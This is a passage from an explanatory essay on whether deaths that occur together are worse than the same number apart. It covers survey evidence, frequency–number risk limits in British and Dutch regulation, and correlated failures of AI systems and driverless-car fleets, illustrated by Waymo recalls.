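In the larger population, the two people who die together are still worse off than the 98 survivors, so dying together removes very little inequality. The order stays the same, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from a third to about half of one percent. In a country of ten million, the planner would value preventing one certain death only 0.005% more than preventing a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. A planner who counts the whole country is therefore close to neutral about floods, crashes and explosions. The planner strongly prefers a shared fate only when a danger threatens most of the people counted. If the planner also counts past and future generations,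 as Fleurbaey's reply suggests, such dangers are even rarer.

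## Are many deaths together worse than the same number apart?

Fleurbaey explains the wish to avoid catastrophes as a worry about later generations. That doesn't fit the US President and Vice President, who take separate planes because somebody has to govern the next day. Yet Rheinberger and Treich think it reasonable for the same President to share a plane with his family. If the family flew separately and one plane crashed, the survivors would be left to grieve.

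### Mourners, doctors and hospital beds

The economist Thomas Schelling argued for flying together in a 1968 paper on the value of life, which Rheinberger and Treich quote. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they travel separately, exactly one will die and the other three will mourn. If they travel together, all four die with probability 1/4 and otherwise all four live, so none of them will mourn another. In both cases, each person's risk is 1/4 and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought that it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together, and that society should encourage them to.

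The argument depends on who is on the plane. Suppose each traveller also has ten friends at home, none shared with the others. The expected number of bereaved friends is ten whether the family flies together or apart, so flying together still reduces total grief. But if the four travellers are strangers, they would not grieve for one another, so Schelling's reason for flying together no longer applies.

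The main reasons for keeping people apart also concern the survivors. A disaster can kill everyone who has a skill that the community needs. Suppose an island has ten doctors, each with a 1/100 risk of dying this year. The island can manage with one doctor, but if all ten die, 500 patients will die before replacements arrive. If the doctors' risks are independent, all ten will almost never die in the same year. If the only risk comes from a boat that all ten share, the probability is 1/100, which adds five expected deaths among patients to the 0.1 among the doctors.

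When many people are hurt at once, more of them may die because rescue services are overwhelmed. A hospital that can treat 20 badly burned people at once might save most of 200 patients who arrive over ten years, but lose most of them if they all arrive in one night. Some losses are also impossible to repair. A village that loses a tenth of its people can recover, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to rebuild it or pass on its customs.

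In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning on a much larger scale. He imagined three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths, that a government could eliminate at some cost. The last two columns show how bad each problem is for a catastrophe-accepting planner, who averages √d, and for a catastrophe-averse planner, who averages d².

| Problem | Average of √d | Average of d² |
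|---|---|---|
| 200 million people die with probability one in a million | 0.014 | 40 billion |
| 400 people die with probability 1/2 | 10 | 80,000 |
| 200 people die for certain | 14.1 | 40,000 |

Sunstein would give the first problem priority. In his view, the deaths of 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as the deaths of 200. He feared that governments would often put this problem last because people neglect unlikely disasters. He thought the same neglect might partly explain why many people showed little concern about global warming.

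### Bad in itself, or bad for what follows?

A planner can treat every death as equally bad and still put the island's doctors on separate boats, by counting patients' deaths as well as doctors'. Expected deaths are then 5.1 with a shared boat and 0.1 with separate boats. This is a reason to avoid disasters, but it isn't catastrophe aversion, because the planner is still choosing the option with fewer expected deaths. Schelling's argument is likewise about a further harm, grief, which a planner can count directly.

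Counting further harm directly is usually better than making u concave to allow for it. A planner who does both counts the same harm twice. A concave u also treats all disasters of the same size alike, although the deaths of ten tourists on that boat might leave no patient without a doctor. Slovic and colleagues argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that accidents signal future trouble, so an accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it leads people to expect more or worse accidents.

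Direct counting becomes impossible when a disaster is large enough. Nobody could list everything that would follow from the deaths of two-thirds of a country. A planner might then reasonably use a concave u as a rough allowance for the real consequences that can't be listed. The planner needn't think that the deaths themselves matter more because they happen together.

Someone who believes that deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together must hold this even when the further harm is the same either way. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) reports in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that many critics find this view morally repugnant because it seems to value lives more highly when they are lost in large numbers. She quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought officials were morally obliged to save as many lives as possible, which implies that many deaths together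 are no worse than the same number apart.

The objection is strong, since a victim loses just as much whether or not other people die too. But it applies equally to catastrophe acceptance. With u(d) = −√d, an accident that kills 300 people is only about 17 times as bad as one that kills a single person, so each of the 300 deaths counts about a seventeenth as much as a death that occurs alone.

Linnerooth-Buyer thinks that people who seem to dislike large numbers of deaths may instead be concerned that one event decides the fate of a whole group. She compares three risks to 1,000 people, each with one expected death. In the first, everyone has an independent risk of 1/1,000. In the second, there is a 1/10 chance that everyone faces an additional risk of 1/100. In the third, all 1,000 die with probability 1/1,000. Someone may prefer the first because it is the least likely to kill many people,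 or because each person's fate is decided separately.

Changing the first risk separates the two motives. Suppose an agency makes a single draw from all the possible sets of victims, giving each set the probability it would have if the risks were independent. Each possible death count is then as likely as it would be with independent risks, so a person who fears only large numbers has no reason to object, but a person who dislikes collective fates does. Linnerooth-Buyer considers the dislike of collective fates easier to defend ethically, although analysts often call it irrational.

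### Gambles with lives

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012 on choices that affect other people's lives. They class 13 as evidence of catastrophe acceptance, three as evidence of catastrophe aversion and three as mixed. The majority is less decisive than it looks, because fairness, dread or the wording of the question could also have affected many of the answers.

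A clean test would hold everyone's risk equal and change only how the deaths are related. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott came close in 1982. They asked 118 people to choose between one certain but unidentified death among 100 people and independent risks for all 100. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death, the less catastrophic option. When Sarin and the decision analyst Robin Keller repeated the study in 1988, 42 of their 53 subjects chose the independent risks.

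Majorities of 85% and 79% in opposite directions make it hard to draw any conclusion. The question also has little to do with catastrophes in the ordinary sense. Option C rarely kills more than a few people, so respondents are mainly choosing between one certain death and a fair chance that nobody dies. People who see the certain death as a sacrifice may refuse to order it, even though the victim is still unknown and everybody's risk is the same.

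Another of Keller and Sarin's questions mainly tests fairness. A disease threatens 100 islanders, each of whom has a 15% risk of dying without a serum that is in short supply. A public health officer can give everyone a low dose, which lowers each person's risk to 10%. Or the officer can give nothing to the 50 people in the south and a double dose to the 50 in the north, which lowers the northerners' risk to 5%. Ten people die on average in both cases, and the deaths are independent. All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal doses.

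Equal doses make the death count more catastrophic, as Keeney's theorem implies, so Rheinberger and Treich count this result as catastrophe acceptance. But the variance of the death count is 9.00 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones. Few people would notice that difference, whereas anyone can see that the southerners get nothing under the unequal option. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the subjects' choices almost perfectly. The subjects chose like a planner whose λ is above 1 in the earlier formula for W, accepting a slightly wider spread in the number of deaths to make the risks equal. Their choice gives no reason to think they would want deaths to happen together if everyone's risk were already the same.

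Wording can reverse people's answers. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would save exactly 200 of them. The other had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The first is the catastrophe-averse choice, and 72% of subjects made it. Other subjects read the same options described by the number of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Of these subjects, 78% chose the second programme.

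In 2001 the political scientist James Druckman tried a third version that gave both the number saved and the number who would die. The certain programme attracted 43% of subjects, compared with 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths. With balanced wording, a modest majority chose the gamble, which was the more catastrophic option. Baruch Fischhoff's 1983 study found a larger majority for the gamble, at least 70% in every version, with between 100 and 100,000 deaths at stake. But Fischhoff described the outcomes as deaths, which he considered the natural wording, and that wording favours the gamble.

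### One large accident or many small ones

Researchers have also asked people which accidents a government should prevent. Slovic and colleagues had several hundred students choose whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though, according to Rheinberger and Treich, reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

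After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for a more detailed study. Researchers asked 222 people in small groups whether 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that only 20% agreed, while 67% disagreed. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found that people wanted to spend more on Underground safety than on road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and that the possibility of large accidents played no part.

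The same people then compared two programmes with equal costs, each expected to prevent 25–30 deaths over 25 years. The programme against small accidents was preferred by 46%, while 23% preferred the programme against large accidents and 31% considered them equally good. Some of this preference came from doubts about whether safety spending would prevent large accidents, which participants thought had unique and unpredictable causes. Anyone who didn't believe the stated number of deaths prevented was comparing an effective programme with a doubtful one.

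Using these answers as evidence about catastrophe aversion has a deeper problem. Lathrop observes that deaths can be bunched by time, place, cause, population group or state of nature. The Underground questions concern time and place, while catastrophe aversion as defined earlier concerns only how many people die in the same state. If 30 people die over 25 years, the total is 30 whether there was one accident or 30, so a planner who applies any u to that total is indifferent between the two. Someone might find 30 separate accidents worse than one, because each brings new fear and disruption, and still reject a gamble in which either everyone dies or nobody does.

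When British researchers later asked similar questions about trains, in 1998, 20% of 130 people considered the possibility of large accidents a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, a follow-up study of 150 people from the London commuter area found that the share was still only 23%. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety*, concluded from these two studies that people's perceptions of a hazard affected their trade-offs between deaths much less than public policy assumed.

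Two larger surveys in 2006, of 1,033 and 1,957 people, did find a small premium for preventing large accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that people valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing a single death in a train accident. For a large accident with a fire in a tunnel, the ratio was 1.11.

Such ratios depend on how researchers average the answers. Suppose half of a group considers a death in a large accident twice as important as one in a small accident, and the other half thinks the reverse. The average of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25, which suggests that the group prefers preventing large accidents, even though it is evenly divided. To avoid this, the researchers adopted an index that gives each person's preferred programme a score of 1 and the other a fraction. They then divided the average score of one programme by that of the other. When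 they applied this index to the Underground answers, the value of preventing a death in a large accident fell from 0.98 to 0.79 times the value for a small one.

*Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* reports that Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, considers this index biased towards low values. The index does give little weight to strong feelings. If one person thinks a death in a large accident is 100 times as important and another thinks the two are equally important, the index gives a ratio of 1.98. If the first person says a million instead of 100, the ratio rises only to 2. But this criticism doesn't affect the simple count in the Underground study, where twice as many people preferred to prevent the small accidents.

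In Sweden, Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2013) asked members of the public and public administrators to imagine they were policy-makers choosing between two safety projects. One project would prevent a single large accident and the other many small ones, but both would save the same number of lives. Members of the public most often chose to prevent the many small accidents. Among the administrators, roughly 40% chose each project and the other 20% were indifferent.

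### Measuring the strength of the aversion

A few researchers have tried to measure how much worse an accident becomes as the number of deaths rises. Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision-Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, questioned 23 people from the Lyon area, including most of the officials who made decisions about industrial hazards there. Each official gave the probability at which an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would seem as bad as a 1/10 chance of one with ten deaths. A neutral planner would answer 1/100 and 1/1,000, and a catastrophe-averse planner would give lower probabilities. The officials were strongly averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because these officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

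Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found no catastrophe aversion among lay people or hazard experts in two tasks with up to 100 deaths. In one task, participants stated the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad, and each answer became part of the next question. This gives a series of death counts in which each step up makes the outcome worse by the same amount. If d deaths have badness d^γ, a researcher can estimate the γ that best fits the answers. A γ above 1 means catastrophe aversion, but most participants had a γ below 1. Abrahamsson and Johansson had found the same in 2006 with up to 1,000 deaths.

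The other task asked people to choose between road safety policies that differed in the numbers of accidents and deaths. The estimate of γ was 0.84, which makes an accident with six deaths about as bad as 4.5 accidents with one death each. Participants gave noticeably more weight to how often accidents happened than to how many people died in them.

The remaining result in favour of catastrophe aversion comes from a 2006 study of electricity generation by Itaoka and colleagues. They asked what people would pay to reduce the risks of fossil fuels and nuclear power, including nuclear accidents that could kill thousands. People's answers depended on the number who might die in an accident and not on its probability. Someone who ignores probabilities will pay as much to prevent a one in a million disaster as a one in a thousand disaster of the same size. This looks like extreme catastrophe aversion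 but may only reflect difficulty with small numbers. The study also can't separate the effect of an accident's size from the effect of the dread many people feel about nuclear power. Rheinberger and Treich think dread and lack of control help explain why this result differs from the one for roads.

### Experiments with money

In all these surveys the deaths were hypothetical, so a careless answer had no consequences. Experiments with money avoid this problem, though they are weaker evidence about lives. Rohde and Rohde (2011) found that people preferred their chances of a gain to be independent of other people's. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might affect them alone than against one they would share with others. Both results suggest that people care how their outcomes compare with other people's, and the second suggests that a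 shared loss is easier to bear.

Other experiments give less clear results. In some, one person chooses between a coin toss that gives two players the same prize, either $5 or $50 each, and a toss that gives one of them $5 and the other $50. Each player has an even chance of $5 or $50 under both. A dislike of unequal outcomes is a reason to favour a shared fate, so it should lead people to choose the shared prize. Rheinberger and Treich find no clear evidence that people choose it more often than the unequal one.

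Milinski and colleagues (2008) simulated a collective disaster with groups of six players. Each player had €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost everything with probability 0.9. Only half of the ten groups reached the target. But we can learn little from this about attitudes to catastrophe, because preventing the disaster was also the best way to make money. Each player would keep €20 for certain if everyone paid €2 a round, but could expect only €4 on average if nobody paid. The groups failed because their members couldn't talk to each other, and groups in later experiments that allowed communication succeeded far more often.

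### Why most people accept the larger disaster

One likely reason is that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people became largely insensitive to the number of lives saved as the number at risk grew. They called this psychophysical numbing, and compared it with the way people notice a small change in a faint light more easily than the same change in a bright one. If 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, people will choose to prevent ten accidents with 100 deaths each over one with 1,000. A planner who wants to follow people's considered values has good reason to discount such an answer, because many who gave it might change their minds once they saw what they had overlooked.

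People's choices may also depend on the number of deaths they are used to. Before posing Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, Olivola and Sagara (2009) showed different people different sets of death tolls, and their choices depended on which set they had seen. Attitudes that change so easily are a weak basis for policy.

Other reasons are easier to defend. In Rheinberger's study, participants said planners should be held accountable for many small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. On this view, a series of small accidents is evidence that somebody has failed to fix a known problem. That is a sensible reason to prevent those accidents first, although it concerns blame rather than the number of deaths in each. A wish to treat people fairly also explains some of the results, as the serum question shows.

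In choices about money, people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. This well-known bias should make a rare disaster seem worse, but most surveys found catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological factors outweighed the bias.

### From a hundred deaths to a hundred million

Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Losses of that size rarely destroy a country's institutions or leave it without doctors, so respondents did not need to consider the strongest reasons for avoiding catastrophes. Someone could prefer preventing 100 separate deaths to preventing one crash that kills 100 people and, without contradiction, still think Sunstein's first problem is by far the most urgent.

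The few surveys with larger numbers don't fill the gap. Fischhoff's choices involved up to 100,000 deaths, but his wording favoured the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich also classify a ranking exercise from Sunstein's 2007 work, with up to 200 million deaths, as catastrophe acceptance. That fits Sunstein's fear that people neglect unlikely disasters, but people can neglect a disaster without judging it less important. The studies asked people to play an unfamiliar role and usually to ignore what their choice would cost society. Most participants were American or European.

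Extending a formula from small accidents to very large ones can therefore lead to absurd conclusions. Rheinberger's value of 0.84 came from road accidents with a few deaths. If a planner applied it to Sunstein's problems, the certain loss of 200 people would be about nine times as bad as a one in a million chance of losing 200 million. The participants never considered such a choice. Their answers are equally compatible with a u that is convex for the first thousand deaths and falls steeply once a society can no longer recover.

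## How do safety regulators limit both kinds of risk?

Few safety regulators choose a function u(d). Many instead set an individual risk limit, which caps the probability that a hazard kills any given person, and a societal risk limit, which caps the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. Rheinberger and Treich observe that the individual limit promotes equal risks, while the societal limit can express either catastrophe aversion or catastrophe acceptance, depending on how the regulator sets it.

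Regulators use such limits for chemical plants, nuclear power stations, dams and the transport of dangerous goods. For existing dams, the US Army Corps of Engineers' 2014 safety regulation set an individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a societal limit that falls proportionally as the number of deaths rises.

An individual limit only caps each person's risk, so it is a weaker requirement than risk equity. Under a cap of 1 in a million a year, a planner may leave one person with a risk of 0.9 in a million and a neighbour with none. But the cap stops a catastrophe-averse planner from concentrating a serious danger on a few people to keep the death toll predictable.

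### Reading a frequency–number chart

A societal limit is usually a line on a frequency–number chart, or FN chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. A hazard's curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten.

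Suppose a plant could have two kinds of accident. One kills 20 people and happens twice per million years on average, and the other kills 200 and happens 0.05 times. The curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people, is level at 2.05 accidents per million years up to 20 deaths, drops to 0.05 between 21 and 200 deaths, and is zero beyond that. The Dutch reference line for industrial sites is 1,000/N² accidents per million years.

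| Deaths, N | Accidents with N or more deaths, per million years | Dutch line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 |

The plant exceeds the line by a factor of 2, since only the highest ratio counts. The larger accident takes the plant over the line, although the smaller one accounts for 40 of the 50 deaths expected in a million years.

A limit of the form k/N^γ is a straight line on this chart, with a slope of −γ. Comparing an accident that kills 10 people with one that kills 100, both exactly on the line, shows what the slope means.

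| Slope | Ten-death accidents per million years | 100-death accidents per million years | Expected deaths from each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 1 | 100 and 100 |
| −2 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 and 10 |

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on a line with a slope of −1. With a slope of −2, the regulator tolerates only a tenth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 100 people as from accidents that kill ten. If the two accidents are equally tolerable at the frequencies on the line, the larger one must be 100 times as bad as the smaller, although it kills only ten times as many people. The function u(d) = −d² gives the same ratio. Any slope steeper than −1 is catastrophe-averse in this sense.

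Regulators had some reason to think the public wanted stricter limits on severe accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, though most later surveys found the opposite.

### British limits

In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published its limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE gives only one figure for societal risk: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its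 estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended the single point into a line with a slope of −1, which is neutral between small and large accidents. It also converted the line into a boundary of about 0.075 expected deaths a year. That is the total for a site whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 5,000 years also reaches the line, but has only 0.01 expected deaths a year.

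HSE preferred expected deaths as a measure because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight. Its policy was also not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern was societal risk. HSE has since withdrawn this guidance. Its website still presents the 2001 framework as the approach its inspectors use, on a page last updated on 31 July 2024. The individual limits and the 50-death criterion therefore still stood in 2025 and 2026, but no official line extended the criterion to other numbers of deaths. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, found that companies apply the societal guidance very unevenly.

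For nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) sets two levels for each target. A site should meet the higher level, and inspectors need not seek further improvements if the risk is below the lower one. For accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. For the risk of death from accidents to any one person off the site, they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year.

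Another target limits the radiation dose to any one person from a single fault. For people off the site, ONR allows 1 millisievert if the fault happens more than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts if it happens less than once in 10,000 years. Like an FN line, this target allows worse outcomes only if they are rarer, but it doesn't depend on how many people receive the dose. ONR last revised the principles in January 2020 and has issued a draft 2026 edition for consultation.

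Both kinds of limit also apply to rocket launches. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires the regulator to consider both individual and societal risk.

### Dutch limits

In the Netherlands, the limit on individual risk is binding, but the limit on societal risk is not. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note from the national public health institute, gives a maximum individual risk of 1 in a million a year for each hazardous activity. The calculation assumes that a person stands outdoors, unprotected, in the same place all year. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, lifelong exposure to this risk would shorten an average life by about a day. In the 1980s there was also a limit of 1 in 100,000 for all activities combined. The current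 rules have no combined limit, so someone who lives near several plants can face a higher total risk.

Dutch law calls societal risk "group risk". A decree in the Staatsblad (2004), the official gazette, defined it by the yearly chances that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die. The government compared these chances with a reference line but never made that line a legal limit. In 2005 and early 2006 the VROM-Inspectie, the environment ministry's inspectorate, investigated 13 companies whose group risk might be above the line.

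The Dutch system changed on 1 January 2024, when a new Environment Act came into force. Municipalities must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, but according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the public safety institute NIPV, national law no longer requires a calculated FN curve. NIPV notes elsewhere that administrators and citizens had found the curve hard to use.

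The new system relies on "attention areas" around a hazard, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people even indoors. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat confirmed that this is still the policy in its letter to parliament *Gezondheid en milieu* (19 September 2025). Analysts map these areas using any accident with a yearly frequency of at least 10⁻²⁰, a cut-off that RIVM calls arbitrary. The probability of an accident therefore has almost no effect on the size of the area.

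Some local rules still use the reference line. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), a policy rule that the city published on 18 February, keeps it for sites and transport routes. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) applies a provincial rule to building plans that could raise group risk above the line. The table compares Rotterdam's figures with the line in HSE's withdrawn guidance.

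| Deaths | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line for sites, slope −2 | Dutch line per kilometre of transport route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |

The Dutch line for sites is 100 times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. But the British line marks where a risk becomes intolerable, while exceeding the Dutch line prompts closer scrutiny. How strict a limit is also depends on what the regulator counts as one hazard. The transport figures are per kilometre, so a 100-kilometre route can meet them even if an accident on it kills ten or more people once a century. In designated industrial areas, including much of Rotterdam's port, a company's calculation excludes the workers,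 so an explosion that killed 200 of them might not appear on its chart.

### Passing one limit and failing the other

Suppose a factory receives toxic gas by tanker. With small deliveries, there are two accidents per million years, each killing the ten people who live nearest. With deliveries ten times as large and a tenth as frequent, there are 0.2 accidents per million years, each killing 100 people. The factory could also divide the small deliveries equally among ten unloading points, each near a different group of ten people. The expected number of deaths is 20 per million years in all three cases.

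| Arrangement | Highest individual risk, in a million per year | Accidents per million years | Ratio to the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deliveries, one point | 2 | 2, each with 10 deaths | 0.2 |
| Large deliveries, one point | 0.2 | 0.2, each with 100 deaths | 2 |
| Small deliveries, ten points | 0.2 | 2, each with 10 deaths | 0.2 |

Small deliveries to one point exceed the Dutch individual risk limit of 1 in a million but stay well below the societal risk line. Large deliveries spread the same expected deaths over 100 people, which brings everyone's risk within the individual limit but puts the factory above the societal line.

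The example shows a tension similar to Keeney's, but it doesn't illustrate his theorem, which assumes independent deaths. If 100 people each had an independent risk of 0.2 in a million, any deaths would almost always occur in separate accidents, and nothing would appear on a chart that starts at ten deaths. The factory exceeds the line because an accident with a large delivery would kill 100 people together. With ten unloading points, the same 100 people have the same equal risks, but the factory meets both limits, even if the regulator treats all ten points as one activity.

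Since both limits are caps, a planner needs to trade one aim against the other only when no affordable design meets both.

### A worst-case rule

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. They showed, as Rheinberger and Treich report, that a regulator who chooses by such a line follows a minimax rule. The regulator judges each option only by the highest ratio of its curve to the line, at whatever number of deaths that occurs, and picks the option whose highest ratio is lowest.

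The Dutch line illustrates the first complaint. Plant A is expected to have 0.11 accidents in a million years, each with 100 deaths. Plant B is expected to have nine accidents with ten deaths each and 0.09 with 100 deaths. Plant A fails, with a ratio of 1.1, and plant B passes, with a ratio of 0.91. Yet plant B has 99 expected deaths in a million years, compared with 11 for plant A. Even a planner who squares the deaths in each accident, as the slope of the line suggests, finds plant B worse, with an expected total of 1,800 compared with 1,100 for plant A.

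The choice can also depend on hazards that it doesn't affect. Suppose a terminal could go to a northern site, with an expected eight ten-death accidents in a million years, or a southern site, with an expected 0.09 accidents that kill 100 over the same period. The highest ratios are 0.8 and 0.9, so the regulator picks the northern site. Now suppose the calculation must also include an existing warehouse, with an expected five ten-death accidents in a million years wherever the terminal goes. The northern ratio rises to 1.3 and the southern one stays at 0.9, so the regulator switches to the southern site.

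Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, or average harm, instead. The regulator gives each possible accident a harm score, such as d^γ for d deaths, multiplies that score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. With γ = 2, the northern site scores 800 and the southern site 900. The warehouse adds 500 to both, so the regulator still picks the northern site. The regulator can also set a maximum total score.

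In a related proposal from 1996, Stallen and colleagues add a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths and set a maximum for the sum. For rare disasters, this is almost entirely a limit on the standard deviation. In the factory example with large deliveries, the expected number of deaths is 0.00002 a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.045.

An expected score makes the regulator's choices consistent, but somebody still has to choose γ. The frequencies are also uncertain. Rheinberger and Treich report that Bedford (2013) considers it a mistake to estimate the probability of each death toll from accident frequencies when events are rare. He proposes a second parameter to allow for the uncertainty. Limit lines have a similar weakness, since nobody can check from experience whether an accident happens once in a billion years. The Dutch calculations also leave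 out sabotage and terrorist attacks, because their probability is hard to estimate and changes from year to year.

A limit line is easier to defend as a trigger for closer review than as a way of ranking options. In Rotterdam, a developer whose plan is above the line must examine safer designs, measures at the source of the danger and escape routes, but the city can still approve the plan. A regulator who uses the line this way isn't committed to a worst-case ranking, although plant B would still not get the scrutiny that plant A gets. Gemeente Rotterdam says the line's purpose is to prevent social disruption. Such disruption, like the strain on hospitals, is a harm in addition to the deaths, so it could justify a steep slope without making any one death count for more.

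Rheinberger and Treich describe other regulators who first discard every option that fails a societal limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. This can eliminate the option with the fewest expected deaths before anyone has considered its advantages. Rheinberger and Treich's main criticism is that such limits have no good theoretical basis.

The second step gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together, because standard cost–benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a single value for each death prevented. HSE's guidance used about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure. All three delivery arrangements have 0.00002 expected deaths a year, so removing the danger is worth £33 a year in each case, whether an accident would kill tens of people or hundreds. However, the guidance expected companies to spend more than the benefit, by a factor that rose as the risk approached the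 limit and might reach 10. This factor can reintroduce catastrophe aversion if the limit is stricter for large accidents.

An analyst can also assign a higher value to each death. In a 2004 book on catastrophes, the judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per death when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Posner chose the higher value to reflect the horror of extinction, so the aversion to catastrophe came from his choice of value, not from the method.

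## What does the trade-off imply for AI systems used by millions?

Bernard and colleagues give the example of better navigation systems in cars, which could both equalize risks and link deaths. These systems would reduce the differences in accident risk that come from drivers' skills and their cars' safety features. But if every car ran the same software, a single bug could make the system fail in all of them on the same day.

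Suppose a careful driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road this year and a careless driver has a 3 in 10,000 chance. A new navigation system gives each of them a 2 in 10,000 chance. If the deaths are independent before and after the change, the chance that both drivers die rises from 3 to 4 in 100 million. But if a bug that would kill both drivers accounts for 1% of each driver's new risk, that chance is about 204 in 100 million. The critical correlation for this transfer is barely below zero, so any positive correlation makes the death count more catastrophic. A good navigation system would also prevent many deaths, so it may well be worth having despite the bug.

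AI makes such cases more common because one company can run the same model for millions of people. Users may depend on the same model or component, separately built models may make similar mistakes, and a failure may spread from one AI system to another. Dividing users among several suppliers protects well against the failure of a shared component but less well against similar mistakes, and it can do harm if failures spread.

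Most of the evidence concerns stalled cars, wrong answers and cheating on tests. It shows that AI failures can be linked, but a planner can't use it to estimate how often linked failures would kill people.

### One fault in a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns its vehicles and updates their software itself, so a software fault can affect all of them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

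The failures were spread over several weeks. One such event occurred in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. A car could fail only if it met a construction zone, so the shared defect made failures more likely to occur together, but not all at once.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. That speed is an advantage of a shared system, but an inadequate repair also reaches everybody. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November because of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for cars that might enter closed freeway lanes. It reported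 no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. Claims Journal adds that the federal regulator was also investigating a late-2025 update meant to make Waymo's cars wait behind stopped school buses. Most of the recorded violations came after Waymo announced that the update was in place.

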